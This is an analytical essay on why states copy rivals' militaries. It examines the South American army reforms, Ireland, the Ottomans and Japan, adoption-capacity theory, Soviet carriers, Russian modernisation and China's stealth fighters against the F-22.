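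The French mission to Brazil began work in 1920 under General Maurice Gamelin, who would command the French army at the start of the Second World War. About twenty officers first went to the staff school, whose course became compulsory for future generals. They rewrote the army's manuals, introduced regular manoeuvres and organised its aviation. They also taught the defensive doctrine that France had adopted after its losses in the trenches. Brazil's army came to resemble Argentina's in organisation but learned a more cautious way of fighting.

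### What three cases can show

Resende-Santos compares three neighbours that started with similar armies and had access to the same European suppliers. He asks whether the state in the greatest danger copied first and most, and uses national archives to find out what officials said they feared. Chile, surrounded by hostile neighbours, reformed first, followed by Argentina and then Brazil. That order fits the idea that danger drove copying, but it could have other causes, so the archives are important.

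| | Chile | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign mission | German, from 1885 | German, from 1899 | French, from 1919 |
| Conscription law | 1900 | 1901 | 1908, first draft 1916 |
| Officers trained in Germany | 130 (1895–1913) | 150 to 175 | Several groups (1906–12) |
| Average army size, 1870–99 | 9,400 | 11,600 | 28,300 |
| Average army size, 1900–29 | 24,900 | 29,000 | 38,100 |

The three armies converged in size because Chile and Argentina more than doubled theirs while Brazil's grew by about a third. The standard deviation fell from about 8,400 men to 5,500, and the largest army went from three times the size of the smallest to about one and a half times. Neither Chile nor Argentina was trying to copy Brazil, whose army was the largest but the least reformed. Whether Chile and Argentina, the fiercest rivals, converged with each other depends on the measure. Argentina's lead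 grew from 2,200 men to 4,100 but shrank in percentage terms from 23% to 16%.

Peru fits the theory less well, even though it had more reason than most to fear Chile. Its average army grew only from 6,500 to 7,800 men, while Chile's went from about one and a half times the size of Peru's to more than three times. The earlier Peruvian average may include troops raised for the War of the Pacific, which would understate later growth. Even so, Peru fell further behind Chile despite hiring French instructors and going through the same reforms. Across the continent, the three big armies grew more than the other seven in both absolute and percentage terms.

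A comparison of three countries cannot separate four or five possible causes. All three eventually copied European armies, so the comparison includes no threatened state that refused to. Chile, Argentina and Brazil were also all republics in which a small elite controlled elections, so comparing them cannot show whether a democracy and a dictatorship would have responded to danger in the same way.

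### Money, rebels and salesmen

Apart from security competition, the most obvious explanation is export earnings. South America's exports grew almost tenfold in real terms between the early 1870s and the late 1920s, and governments needed foreign currency to pay for European officers and guns. Bolivia, Ecuador and Paraguay, the poorest states, built the weakest armies. But Argentina could have afforded a German mission years before it hired one, so wealth cannot explain the timing. *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* treats export income as what made reform possible and the threat of war as its cause. Paraguay fits this account. Its government did little for its army until the mid-1920s, when a dispute with Bolivia was growing. It then bought weapons, reorganised its general staff and hired first a French mission and then an Argentine one.

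Governments also had enemies at home. Argentina suffered about eight major revolts a decade between 1830 and 1899, and in 1880 it forbade its provinces to raise their own forces. After a military rising in 1904, Brazil's reformers hoped that professional training would keep officers busy and out of politics. These motives were real, but South American governments had been putting down revolts for seventy years without building mass armies, so the fear of revolt does not explain why they started building them when they did. A president worried about rebels also might not want to teach every young man to shoot, since reserves of trained civilians are far more useful against a foreign army.

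The arms trade probably had the most influence on which model a country chose. Svartman finds that the 1919 contract gave France a monopoly on supplying Brazil with military advice and equipment. Domingos Neto uses General Gamelin's confidential reports to Paris to show that Gamelin blocked the sale of German telegraph equipment, suggested that France take over the supply of uniform cloth, and asked permission to threaten to withdraw the mission if German firms won an artillery contract. A Rio newspaper called him a "travelling salesman".

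Gamelin's reports also show why historians should be careful with documents that mention a rival. In 1924 the Brazilian war minister, Setembrino de Carvalho, asked him about a new French cannon, apparently worried that Argentina was buying it. Gamelin suspected that the question was cover for a planned purchase of Krupp guns through the Swedish firm Bofors. If he was right, a historian who found only the question would mistake a commercial deal for security competition. However, salesmen did not create the border disputes, and they sold much more when governments were afraid. The missions also began in the countries around Chile and spread outward, which is hard to explain if the sellers were in control, since they had good reason to try Brazil, the largest market, first.

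### A Prussian army in appearance

In *The Grand Illusion* (1999), William Sater and Holger Herwig draw on archives in Chile, Germany, Austria, Britain and the United States to argue that Chile's army copied only the most superficial features of the German military and became large but ineffective. They say German institutions did not suit Chile, and that political infighting, greed and corruption made matters worse. Despite the drill and uniforms, soldiers were badly fed, poorly equipped and low in morale, and many of the German trainers sought profits from arms sales and land deals.

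Molina Lizana rejects this conclusion and calls their book a kind of black legend. He correctly points out that a school that had taught mostly civilian subjects began training its students to be officers. But a better curriculum does not show that the army could supply itself in the field, and Chile fought no foreign war after the 1880s that could have settled the question. The evidence from Bolivia is clearer. Bolivia hired French and German missions, introduced conscription and reorganised its military schools, but its army remained small, badly trained and political, and it lost the Chaco War (1932–1935) to Paraguay.

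Argentina's reforms also fell short of the German model. Men who owed two years of service could pay men who owed six months to swap places, which revived an old practice of hiring substitutes. Exemptions encouraged evasion and some corruption. General Rafael Aguirre calculated that the system would need twenty-five years to produce its full results. Cornut dates its completion to about 1930, after lawmakers had replaced or amended the main laws many times.

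Statistics do not resolve the dispute about Chile, which Sater and Herwig accuse of superficial reform. The V-Dem project, which asks experts to rate political institutions, scores how far armies appointed officers on merit. Chile's average rose from 1.59 before 1900 to 2.92 afterwards, the largest improvement in South America, while Argentina's and Brazil's scores did not change. But these scores deserve little weight, because the same experts give Argentina the highest score on the continent for the years before 1900, when its own war ministry was reporting that almost none of its officers had proper training.

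Sater and Herwig's finding, if correct, weakens the evidence for convergence but not for emulation. Chile plainly copied Germany and Argentina reacted to Chile, but two rivals that acquire the same general staff on paper may still differ greatly in what they can do with it. Part of the argument still holds if the Argentines believed that Chile had become a South American Prussia, because they then had reason to respond even if the belief was wrong. Neither government could see inside the other's barracks very well, but both could see the rifles, the parades and the conscription laws. Competition based on these visible signs can make armies look alike for decades without making them equally good.

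### Fewer rebellions, as many coups

These armies seem to have deterred revolts. One dataset, compiled from more than 250 historical sources, covers revolts with at least 500 rebels in ten South American countries between 1830 and 1929. Rebellions led from outside the state, such as risings by opposition parties, fell from about 22 a decade before 1900 to 9 a decade afterwards. Between the last three decades of the nineteenth century and the first three of the twentieth, they fell from six to one in Argentina and from two to none in Chile. In the simplest statistical model, which allows for lasting differences between countries and for shocks common to all of them, each additional 10,000 soldiers was associated with about 30% fewer such revolts. This is a correlation, but politicians at the time also thought that stronger armies discouraged rebellion. In 1911 Uruguay's Blanco Party stopped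 some of its leaders from rebelling because they would be at a "notorious disadvantage" against the army.

An army can therefore be strong enough to frighten rebels armed with lances and old rifles and still be far from matching the German army it copied. The revolt figures are evidence that these armies grew stronger, but the rebels were much weaker opponents than a neighboring state's army.

Revolts from inside the state, mainly military coups, fell only slightly, from about seven a decade to six. Officers already had the troops and weapons they needed, and professional training made some of them confident that they could govern better than civilians. In Brazil, young officers trained at the new schools rebelled in 1922 and again in 1924, when the authorities arrested most of the students at the army's French-run flying school. Chile's first decades without a major revolt from outside the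 state ended with two military coups in the 1920s. Kirkendall counts weaker civilian authority over the armed forces among the long-term results of reforms that civilian governments had introduced.

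## Do states copy what works or what looks modern?

Fear of a rival is a poor explanation for why countries with no serious quarrel with Chile, such as Colombia, hired Chilean officers to train their armies. Sociologists who study organisations argue instead that governments copy whatever other governments and professional soldiers regard as proper, whether or not it helps to win wars. On this view, a new state sets up a general staff largely because states are expected to have one, as they are to have a flag.

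The idea comes from research on firms, schools and other civilian organisations. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as their managers try to change them. They argue that the state and the professions had taken over from market competition, which Waltz thought made firms alike. They describe three processes. In the coercive process, an organisation meets the demands of another that it depends on, as when an ally attaches conditions to military aid. In the mimetic process, an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful. In the normative process, professionals who trained in the same schools carry the same ideas of good practice into different organisations.

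DiMaggio and Powell also argue that motives change as a practice spreads. Early adopters usually want to perform better, whereas late adopters may want only to avoid seeming outdated. If this holds for armies, the threats states face should predict which of them copy first but not which copy last.

World-society theory, developed by the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues, extends the argument to whole countries. Its proponents point out that very different countries have set up similar universities and school curricula, often with encouragement from international organisations. In *World Society and the Transformation of National Defense*, Jakobi (2009) calls the military a critical case for the theory because defence is so central to national authority that foreign models should have least influence there. Using data from 50 countries, Jakobi found that armies had come to resemble civilian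 organisations in their aims and how they organised service.

But neorealists would expect some of the same changes. Armies shrank and moved from conscripts to volunteers after the Soviet threat disappeared. Volunteers were also more useful in the new missions abroad, since political and legal limits usually kept governments from sending conscripts. France, for example, could deploy only a small part of its forces in the Gulf War of 1991. Jakobi acknowledges that the data come from a single period and do not separate the influence of world culture from such practical reasons.

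Weapons may spread in the same way. In Katzenstein's (1996) collection *The Culture of National Security*, Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman argue that states acquire advanced weapons partly as symbols of modern statehood. If so, a country's ties to international organisations should help predict its arms purchases even after accounting for its disputes with neighbours, and the effect should be larger for supersonic jets than for trucks.

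### Where the two explanations disagree

Neorealists and sociologists both expect armies to look alike, so likeness alone cannot decide between them. They disagree about four other things.

| | If states copy for security | If states copy for legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who copies? | Threatened states first, and most thoroughly | New states and those with the closest foreign ties, threatened or not |
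| Which model? | The army that has proved itself in war | The army with the most prestige, or the one that trained the officers |
| Does the copy fit local needs? | Mostly, because states drop what does not help them | Often not, because states take over the standard form whole |
| What happens without a threat? | Copying slows or stops | Copying continues |

The choice of model is usually the least helpful of these, because victory brings prestige. A government that hired Prussian officers after 1870 could have done so because Prussia's methods worked or because they looked modern. A bad fit is also ambiguous, since a state that copied for security may have misjudged what it needed or run out of money. The most useful cases are states that faced little danger, and states that faced danger but plainly needed a different kind of army from the standard one.

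### Ireland's regular army

Ireland won independence in 1922 after a guerrilla war against Britain, which remained the only country able to invade it easily. Ireland could not hope to match the British army in open battle, but many of its officers knew how to make an occupation hard to sustain. A government thinking only of security might therefore have prepared for another guerrilla war. Theo Farrell, a scholar of military change, traced the army's development from 1922 to 1942 and found that it instead organised itself as a small conventional force on British lines. Farrell attributes this to an international belief, shared by Irish officers, about what a professional army should be.

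Evidence from the 1930s supports this, since Irish officers considered guerrilla warfare but still preferred the standard form of army. The army had fewer than 5,000 men in 1931, according to The Irish Story's *The Irish Defence Forces in the 1930s*, and the Department of Finance blocked attempts to set up factories for tanks and ammunition. The army did acquire two Swedish light tanks. In 1934 its intelligence branch drew up tentative plans that recommended a guerrilla-style defence. North Strand Bombing's *The Irish Army During the Emergency* (2010) recounts that in the same year the general staff began asking for four regular brigades, and later six, to defend the country against outside attack, particularly by Britain.

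Part of this has more practical explanations. The army took shape in the civil war of 1922–1923, when it had to capture towns and then hunt guerrillas. *The Irish Civil War* (Gleeson, 2024) describes how it won by combining conventional and irregular operations. The army also employed many former British soldiers, whose service Whelan (2006) documents. Whelan's evidence fits both views, since veterans are a good example of professionals who carry their old army's habits into a new one, but they were also the cheapest trained instructors a poor government could find. Ireland had also promised that nobody would use its territory as a base for attacking Britain. A regular force that could hold ports and airfields made that promise more believable than a plan to harass an invader after the landing.

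The size of Ireland's army depended more on the threat of invasion than its organisation did. Irish governments spent little while invasion seemed unlikely, and the reserve they created in 1934 shrank from a peak of over 9,000 men to about 4,000 when it was called up in 1939. After Germany overran France in 1940, the army grew to roughly 40,000. Threat seems to explain how much Ireland spent on its army, but officers' professional beliefs better explain why the money went to brigades.

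### Two empires facing Europe

Ottoman Turkey and Meiji Japan allow a different comparison, because Western powers threatened both and both eventually borrowed from Western armies. The political scientist Emily Goldman studied how Western military models spread to the two empires, and her *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) examines why countries differ in what they adopt. She distinguishes three stages of diffusion: information about a practice arrives, leaders decide to adopt it, and institutions absorb it. The distinction matters because a foreign threat can push leaders to adopt a practice but cannot make an officer corps absorb unfamiliar ideas. Cultural theorists expect a model to spread more easily between similar societies, and into societies that tolerate cultural diversity.

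The timing of Japan's military reforms fits neorealism well. Japan's rulers were secure at home and far from any strong enemy, so they made no major reforms until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry brought warships into Tokyo Bay. Japan then copied Britain's navy and the French and German armies on a large scale. If prestige were the main cause, Japan would probably have started earlier, because the Japanese had been learning about European weapons and science from Dutch traders at Nagasaki for generations.

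Japan also worked hard to look modern. Western powers had imposed treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts, and would not give up this privilege until Japan had legal institutions they respected. The Japanese government adopted Western law codes and entertained foreign diplomats at balls in a European-style hall that opened in Tokyo in 1883. Looking respectable was a way to regain sovereignty, so Japanese leaders did not have to choose between copying for security and copying for legitimacy.

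The Ottomans are harder for neorealists to explain. Kadercan (2014), in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, points out that they had enemies on nearly every side, including Russia, Venice and Safavid Iran, and that the pressure on them grew from the sixteenth century onward. Yet they began structural reform of their army only in 1826. Kadercan rejects the old view that Islam or a sense of superiority blinded the Ottomans, because they had imported European weapons and allied with Christian states when it suited them. Kadercan instead blames the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, who were strong enough to block changes that threatened their privileges until Sultan Mahmud II destroyed them.

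Cultural overlap does not explain the contrast well either. The Ottomans had fought, traded and negotiated with Europeans for centuries, so by that measure they should have found European methods easier to adopt than the Japanese did. Japan's greater openness to foreign ideas is a more promising explanation, but it needs evidence from before 1853, because Japan's later copying is what the openness is meant to explain.

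The Ottoman lag is also easy to exaggerate. *Reflections on Japanese and Turkish Modernization and Global History* reports an influential comparison by Robert Ward and Dankwart Rustow, who placed Japan's political take-off between 1868 and 1890 and Turkey's forty years later, between 1908 and 1928. But the Ottomans began military reform first, as Mahmud started 27 years before Perry arrived in Japan. In *Islam-Christian Transfers of Military Technology*, Aksan writes that historians still know few specifics about what the Ottomans took from Europe and how they used it, and describes the exchange as a cultural conversation rather than a transfer of technology.

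### Can states learn from war?

The political scientist Jason Sharman doubts an assumption that neorealists and their critics tend to share, that observers can tell which army is better. He disputes the military revolution thesis, which Kinkel's (2019) review of *Empires of the Weak* summarises. According to the thesis, guns and new fortresses forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise larger, better-trained armies and build the bureaucracies to run them, and this competition made European states strong enough to conquer much of the world. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* (2018) argues that the expeditions Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe.

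In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman argues that much military copying follows fashion and the desire for legitimacy, because governments struggle to learn from war which methods work. Major wars are rare, and victory in each has many causes, including money, allies, terrain, disease and luck. By the time a government has seen enough wars to judge a method, weapons and enemies may have changed. Non-European armies often did better by fighting differently from Europeans than by imitating them.

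A victory can be weak evidence that a winner's methods work. Suppose that observers in the 1860s give even odds to two possibilities: a general staff raises the chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%, or it makes no difference. The chance of two wins is 0.36 if the staff helps and 0.25 if it does not, so after Prussia wins twice, the observers should be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.25), or 59%, confident that it helps. If the first possibility were instead a rise to 80%, their confidence should still reach only about 72%. Most governments that hired German instructors seem to have been much surer than that.

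However, governments can judge a military by more than whether it won. Foreign officers could see that Prussia moved its armies to the frontier faster than France did in 1870, and they could time their own troop movements in peacetime. A general staff mostly improves things that observers can measure, such as mobilisation and supply. Sharman's doubt applies more to judgements about tactics, morale and leadership, because peacetime exercises are a poor substitute for fighting.

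Foreign observers of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 sometimes drew the wrong lessons from it. Akyuz (2021) follows Colonel Pertev, whom the Ottomans sent to watch the Japanese army. Pertev was the only Ottoman officer there and saw only the operations of the Japanese Third Army. He also had to act as an envoy, meeting generals and the emperor, because the two empires had no diplomatic relations. Observers from several countries came home admiring Japan's military ideology as well as its methods, and some urged their governments to copy that ideology. Many European officers concluded that infantry with enough spirit could storm positions held by machine guns, and their armies suffered heavy casualties in 1914 as a result.

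### Copying under uncertainty

Neorealists can accept most of this without giving up their theory. A government that does not know why its rival won may reasonably copy the rival's whole system, including its useless parts, because leaving out the part that mattered could be disastrous. This is much the same behaviour as DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic process, in which organisations that are unsure what to do copy successful ones. The neorealist account differs in holding that states copy because they are in danger, so the most threatened states should copy first and most fully. Chile, Argentina and Brazil roughly did this, and Japan did it after 1853.

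This reply preserves the claim that threat causes emulation, but it weakens Waltz's expectation that competition spreads successful practices. If states cannot tell which practices succeed, competition may spread bad ones as readily as good ones. Rivals would still grow alike, but their similarity would not be evidence that either army was well designed.

A more radical objection is that threats are partly a product of culture. Pretorius (2008), in *The Security Imaginary*, argues that societies interpret their surroundings before they respond to them, and that foreign military models help shape the interpretation. Apartheid South Africa imagined itself as a Western outpost facing a "total communist onslaught", and acquiring Western weapons reinforced that picture. Pretorius also questions the usual account of Singapore, in which its small size and its separation from Malaysia in 1965 compelled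 it to adopt advanced American methods. Singapore's close military ties with the United States may have influenced which dangers its officers noticed.

Pretorius is right that governments can exaggerate danger, and that they can learn to do so from an imported doctrine. But if a threat is only what a society imagines, researchers could never show that a state copied another's military without facing one, so they still need observable signs of danger, such as contested borders.

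### Cases that fit badly

Neorealists have the most trouble explaining the Ottoman delay and the Irish general staff's request for brigades. They can say that the Ottomans lacked clear proof that European methods were better, since Ottoman armies trapped Peter the Great on the River Pruth in 1711 and recovered Belgrade from Austria in 1739. That defence weakens after Russia badly defeated the Ottomans in the war of 1768–1774, because the Janissaries survived for another half century. In Ireland the difficulty is the direction of reform. The general staff wanted brigades, although the threat from Britain gave officers a reason to prepare for the guerrilla war that their own intelligence branch recommended.

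Sociologists have trouble explaining why copying so often follows a military threat. Japan ignored Europe's prestige for two centuries and began copying only after foreign warships arrived, and Ireland built its regular army in earnest only when invasion looked possible. Sociologists also have trouble explaining states without an army. Iceland has never had a standing army, yet other governments treat it as a normal state. A neorealist would point out that the United States protects it.

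Costa Rica fits neither explanation well. José Figueres, its leader after a civil war, abolished the army in December 1948. Within days, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua, and they did so again in 1955. Costa Rica appealed both times to the Organization of American States, whose members include the United States, and never rebuilt its army. That looks like a weak state relying on allies, as neorealists would expect, but such reliance does not explain why Figueres gave up the army before he knew whether help would come. He had just defeated that army in the civil war and had more to fear from its officers than from Nicaragua.

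## Why do some rivals decline to copy, or try and fail?

Costa Rica could have rebuilt its army but chose not to. Other states that fall behind a rival want to catch up but lack the money, organisation or technical skill. Refusing to copy is much stronger evidence against the neorealist claim than being unable to, but the two are hard for outsiders to tell apart.

### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains why some states are unable to copy a military innovation. Horowitz argues that how fast and how far an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. He calls the monetary cost financial intensity, which is higher when each unit is expensive and when states cannot buy the technology commercially. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how it recruits,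 trains, promotes and fights. Horowitz expects forces to have more of it if they are young, experiment often and define their purpose broadly.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads fast and widely, so the first user's advantage soon disappears | New and flexible forces adopt it, while established ones lag |
| High cost | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of the rest | Few states adopt it, and the first user keeps its lead for longer |

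Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, because even a few crude bombs make a state far more dangerous. The cost kept most states from building them, and many that could have afforded them relied on American protection instead. As knowledge spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, the cost fell and poorer states could build them too. A state can also pay for a nuclear programme gradually, whereas a battleship is useless until it is finished.

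Battle fleets were expensive too. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, carried the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's. Horowitz argues this helped newer naval powers such as Germany, which had fewer old ships and habits to give up.

Suicide bombing takes little money but requires drastic change, because it uses up trained members and because a group with many layers of command has more people who can object. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, but al-Qaeda did. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli found faults in the statistics on 233 groups behind this part of the theory. In their *Authors' Response* (2015) to Horowitz, they point out that he measured a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had dissolved long before, so a group that lasted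 one year could count as 23 years old. Horowitz replied that the important distinction is whether a group formed before or after 1981, the year he treats as the tactic's debut. But 18 of the 41 groups that adopted it formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and may have formed with the tactic already in mind.

Their more damaging criticism is that Horowitz assumed every group wanted to use suicide bombing, and so treated any group that did not as unable to. They added a measure of how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, to indicate how much the group stood to gain from unconventional tactics. The effect of a group's age was then no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so counting armoured vehicles is a poor measure of the incentive. His objection is fair, but it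 does not justify the original assumption. The same problem arises with states, and the Soviet navy is a good example.

### The Soviet Union and the aircraft carrier

Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and reorganisation. Besides buying the ship, a navy has to train pilots to land on a moving deck at night, teach crews to launch and recover aircraft in quick succession, and promote aviators over officers who made their careers in battleships. Horowitz found that most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

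The Soviet Union did the same for about three decades after 1945. Stalin left large carriers out of the postwar building programme, and Nikita Khrushchev thought big surface ships were obsolete in the missile age. The navy built hundreds of submarines and trained land-based bomber crews to attack American carriers. This offsetting strategy suited a continental power that needed to keep American ships away from its coast more than it needed to bomb distant countries.

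The Soviet navy then moved towards copying American carriers. In 1975 it commissioned the *Kiev*, which carried helicopters, missiles and about a dozen short-range jets that took off vertically. Soviet pilots first landed conventional fighters on a ship in 1989, 67 years after the Americans, and that ship launched them from a ramp because it had no catapults. The *Ulyanovsk*, a nuclear-powered ship with catapults, would have been much more like an American carrier, but Ukraine scrapped the unfinished hull in 1992.

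Cost alone cannot explain the long delay, since the Soviet Union could pay for an enormous submarine fleet. Its leaders mostly did not want carriers until the 1970s. Horowitz's theory fits the later period better, because the navy then had to learn by trial what the Americans had practised for decades. The Soviet Union collapsed before its navy had finished learning.

### Threat gives a motive, but not the means

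Taliaferro's amendment to neorealism focuses on the state rather than the innovation. It holds that external danger gives a state the motive to respond, but that its power to extract money, labour and soldiers from its society shapes the response. That power comes from institutions, such as a tax service that obeys the central government, and from nationalism and ideology, which can make people more willing to pay and serve. Dall'Agnol sets out the theory's predictions as four combinations.

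| | High threat | Low threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | Copies the most successful military | Innovates |
| Weak state | Tries to copy and struggles | Persists with what it has, or buys more of it |

Taliaferro's *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* contrasts how China and Japan, neighbours with cultural ties, responded to the same Western threat in the mid-nineteenth century. After 1868 Japan's new government abolished the feudal domains and introduced a national land tax and conscription. The Chinese court left much of its modernisation to provincial governors who raised their own funds, so China acquired several separate fleets and armies. When Japan attacked in 1894, one regional fleet did most of the fighting at sea and lost.

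The prediction that strong, threatened states will copy assumes there is someone to copy. In the 1970s the United States was strong and faced a dangerous rival, but no other military was far enough ahead to serve as a model, so it innovated, developing precision weapons, sensors and digital networks. The prediction therefore applies to followers, whose ability to extract resources is also the most likely to be in doubt.

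### Russia turns from offsetting to copying

Russia was weak in the 1990s and relied on nuclear weapons to offset American conventional strength. Dall'Agnol rates the threat to Russia as low then, because nobody could have destroyed its nuclear forces in a first strike. The threat rose in December 2001, when the United States announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences.

The Russian state was recovering at the same time. *State capacity, military modernisation and balancing* cites a rise in tax revenue from 9.2% of GDP in 1998 to 24.5% in 2006. By Taliaferro's reasoning, a threatened state with money should have begun to copy. Instead, Russia looked for cheaper weapons that could disrupt Western ones, abandoned a rearmament programme begun in 2000, and achieved little with another announced in 2006.

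In August 2008 Russia defeated Georgia in five days, but the campaign embarrassed its commanders. Some officers had to give orders by civilian mobile phone or motorcycle courier, and Russia had no working optical reconnaissance satellite. The defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, admitted that only about 10% of the military's equipment was modern. Two months after the war he announced that smaller brigades would replace divisions and that professional sergeants would replace conscripts. A programme signed in 2010 set aside 20 trillion roubles to raise the share of modern equipment to 70% by 2020.

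Dall'Agnol argues that Russia was copying the American way of war used in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which digital networks link mobile units to long-range precision weapons. Russia had thus moved from offsetting American conventional strength to imitating it. Its restored finances made the military reform possible but did not prompt it, since Russia had the money about four years before the war in Georgia.

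Russia copied only in part. It kept conscription, brought back some divisions and met much of its modernization target by upgrading Soviet tanks, aircraft and missiles. The modern share of its equipment reached 68.5% in 2020, but that figure doesn't measure performance. In 2022 Russian columns advancing on Kyiv ran short of fuel, and some units again used mobile phones and unencrypted radios, more than thirteen years after the war in Georgia had exposed the same weakness.

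### Why weapons have become harder to copy

If copying costs less than innovating, a country that starts behind should be able to catch up quickly. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the advantage of backwardness. China-US Focus' *Why We Should Worry About China's Relative Backwardness in Military Technology* (2017) applies the idea to China and warns that its armed forces could eventually surpass America's by imitating them. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the advantage was real in 1900 but has shrunk because weapons have become much more complex.

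A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two of them may interfere with each other through heat, vibration, electrical noise or software. An aircraft with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. That is a 600-fold rise in parts and about a 360,000-fold rise in pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, so the pair count greatly overstates the work involved, but it shows why the difficulty of fitting parts together has grown much faster than the difficulty of making them.

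Gilli and Gilli say complexity obstructs a follower partly because it raises the absorptive capacity a state needs, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past projects that allow it to use foreign knowledge. Civilian industry once supplied much of this. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make aircraft engines. A stealth aircraft, whose shape and coating return very little radar energy, leaves far less room for error. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil its stealth.

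Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, most of the staff who knew how to make it had left and few records remained. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

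The science behind stealth was never a secret. Gilli and Gilli observe in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the principles of stealth date from the nineteenth century, yet the technology has spread very slowly. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published some of the mathematics that American engineers later used to design stealth aircraft, but the Soviet Union never fielded one.

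### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's response to the *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They chose these cases because China should have had the easier task if globalisation and espionage help imitators.

Germany bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876. Tirpitz held back research on turbines and long-range guns because he feared that costlier ships would lose him political support. German yards kept developing outdated designs until late 1905, although they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903. Once Germany committed itself, it caught up within a few years, largely by drawing on its civilian industry. Six inches of Krupp steel plate protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a rival British plate, and German firms were building good turbines by 1910–1911.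 At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit. Visibility and training also affect hit rates, but the two fleets had comparable technology.

China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive access to foreign technology. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters, and China also obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Foreign aerospace companies set up in China, and Russia and Israel supplied know-how. The J-20, the stealth fighter China commissioned in 2017, was still less stealthy than the F-22 from the sides and rear. China spent about $22 billion on a domestic engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but one exploded in a ground test in 2015. In 2018, three of the four J-20s at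 China's main air show flew with Russian engines.

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article, and *International Security* printed their reply with Gilli and Gilli's answer as *Correspondence* (2019). In his book, Horowitz had treated specific technologies as fairly easy to copy and the reorganisation needed to use them as the hard part. Gilli and Gilli argue that making the weapon is itself hard. They may both be right about different innovations, since carriers take unusual skill to operate and stealth fighters take unusual skill to manufacture.

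The comparison also overstates the gap between Germany and China because it starts the two counts at different points. Gilli and Gilli say Germany took three to five years, counted from the *Dreadnought*, and China more than twenty, counted from the start of its own programme. If both counts start when the rival's weapon entered service, Germany's first equivalent ship took three years (1906 to 1909), though it still lacked turbines, and China's fighter took twelve (2005 to 2017). China still looks slower, but by a smaller margin.

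Their estimate of China's savings also needs correcting. They put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22 at $143 million, which implies that China saved 16 to 30%, not the 14 to 20% they report. They had little direct evidence about the J-20's electronics, so they inferred weakness from reported trouble with its flight-control software, which is only suggestive.

### Stealth in 2026

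China has closed much of the gap since 2019. It began fitting new J-20s with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, and in 2023 a J-20 flew with the more powerful engine its designers had intended. A second stealth fighter, the J-35A, appeared in public in 2024, and that December observers photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight.

Whether the J-20 equals the F-22 is still uncertain, because the two have never fought each other and the decisive measurements are secret. General Ken Wilsbach, then commander of American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "a dominating aircraft", according to TWZ's *China's J-20 Isn't A Dominating Aircraft, USAF General Says*. Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, argues that neither Russia nor China is America's equal in stealth. 19FortyFive's *China's J-20 Vs. America's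 F-22 And F-35* describes the gap between the Chinese and American fighters as narrowing rapidly but still important.

Numbers may matter as much as quality. By 2022 China had built an estimated 160 to 200 J-20s, about as many as the 187 operational F-22s the United States built before it stopped production in 2011. Another commentary, published by 19FortyFive in June 2026, argues that China is building enough aircraft to make up for their shortcomings. Germany, by contrast, matched Britain's ships in quality before 1914 but never in number, and at Jutland it had 16 modern battleships against Britain's 28.

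Gilli and Gilli were right that China could not produce an F-22 by stealing, and they never claimed that it was bound to fail. But their evidence supports a long delay better than lasting American superiority. China built a large stealth force after about two decades of expensive work, which only the United States had done before.

### When rivals copy

Taken together, these cases suggest five conditions that make a state more likely to copy a rival and to succeed.

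- **Visible success.** Foreign governments can see that the practice works, as they could when American precision weapons destroyed Iraqi forces in 1991. The political scientists whom China-US Focus quotes add that challengers prefer to copy when they know little about how well alternatives would work.
- **Acute threat.** The state has reason to fear the rival soon. Russia shows that a poor performance in its own war can be the trigger even when the enemy is weak.
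- **Affordable cost.** The government can raise the money, and copying is cheaper than countering the weapon or inventing something else.
- **Small organisational change.** The force can use the innovation without retraining most of its people or displacing its senior officers.
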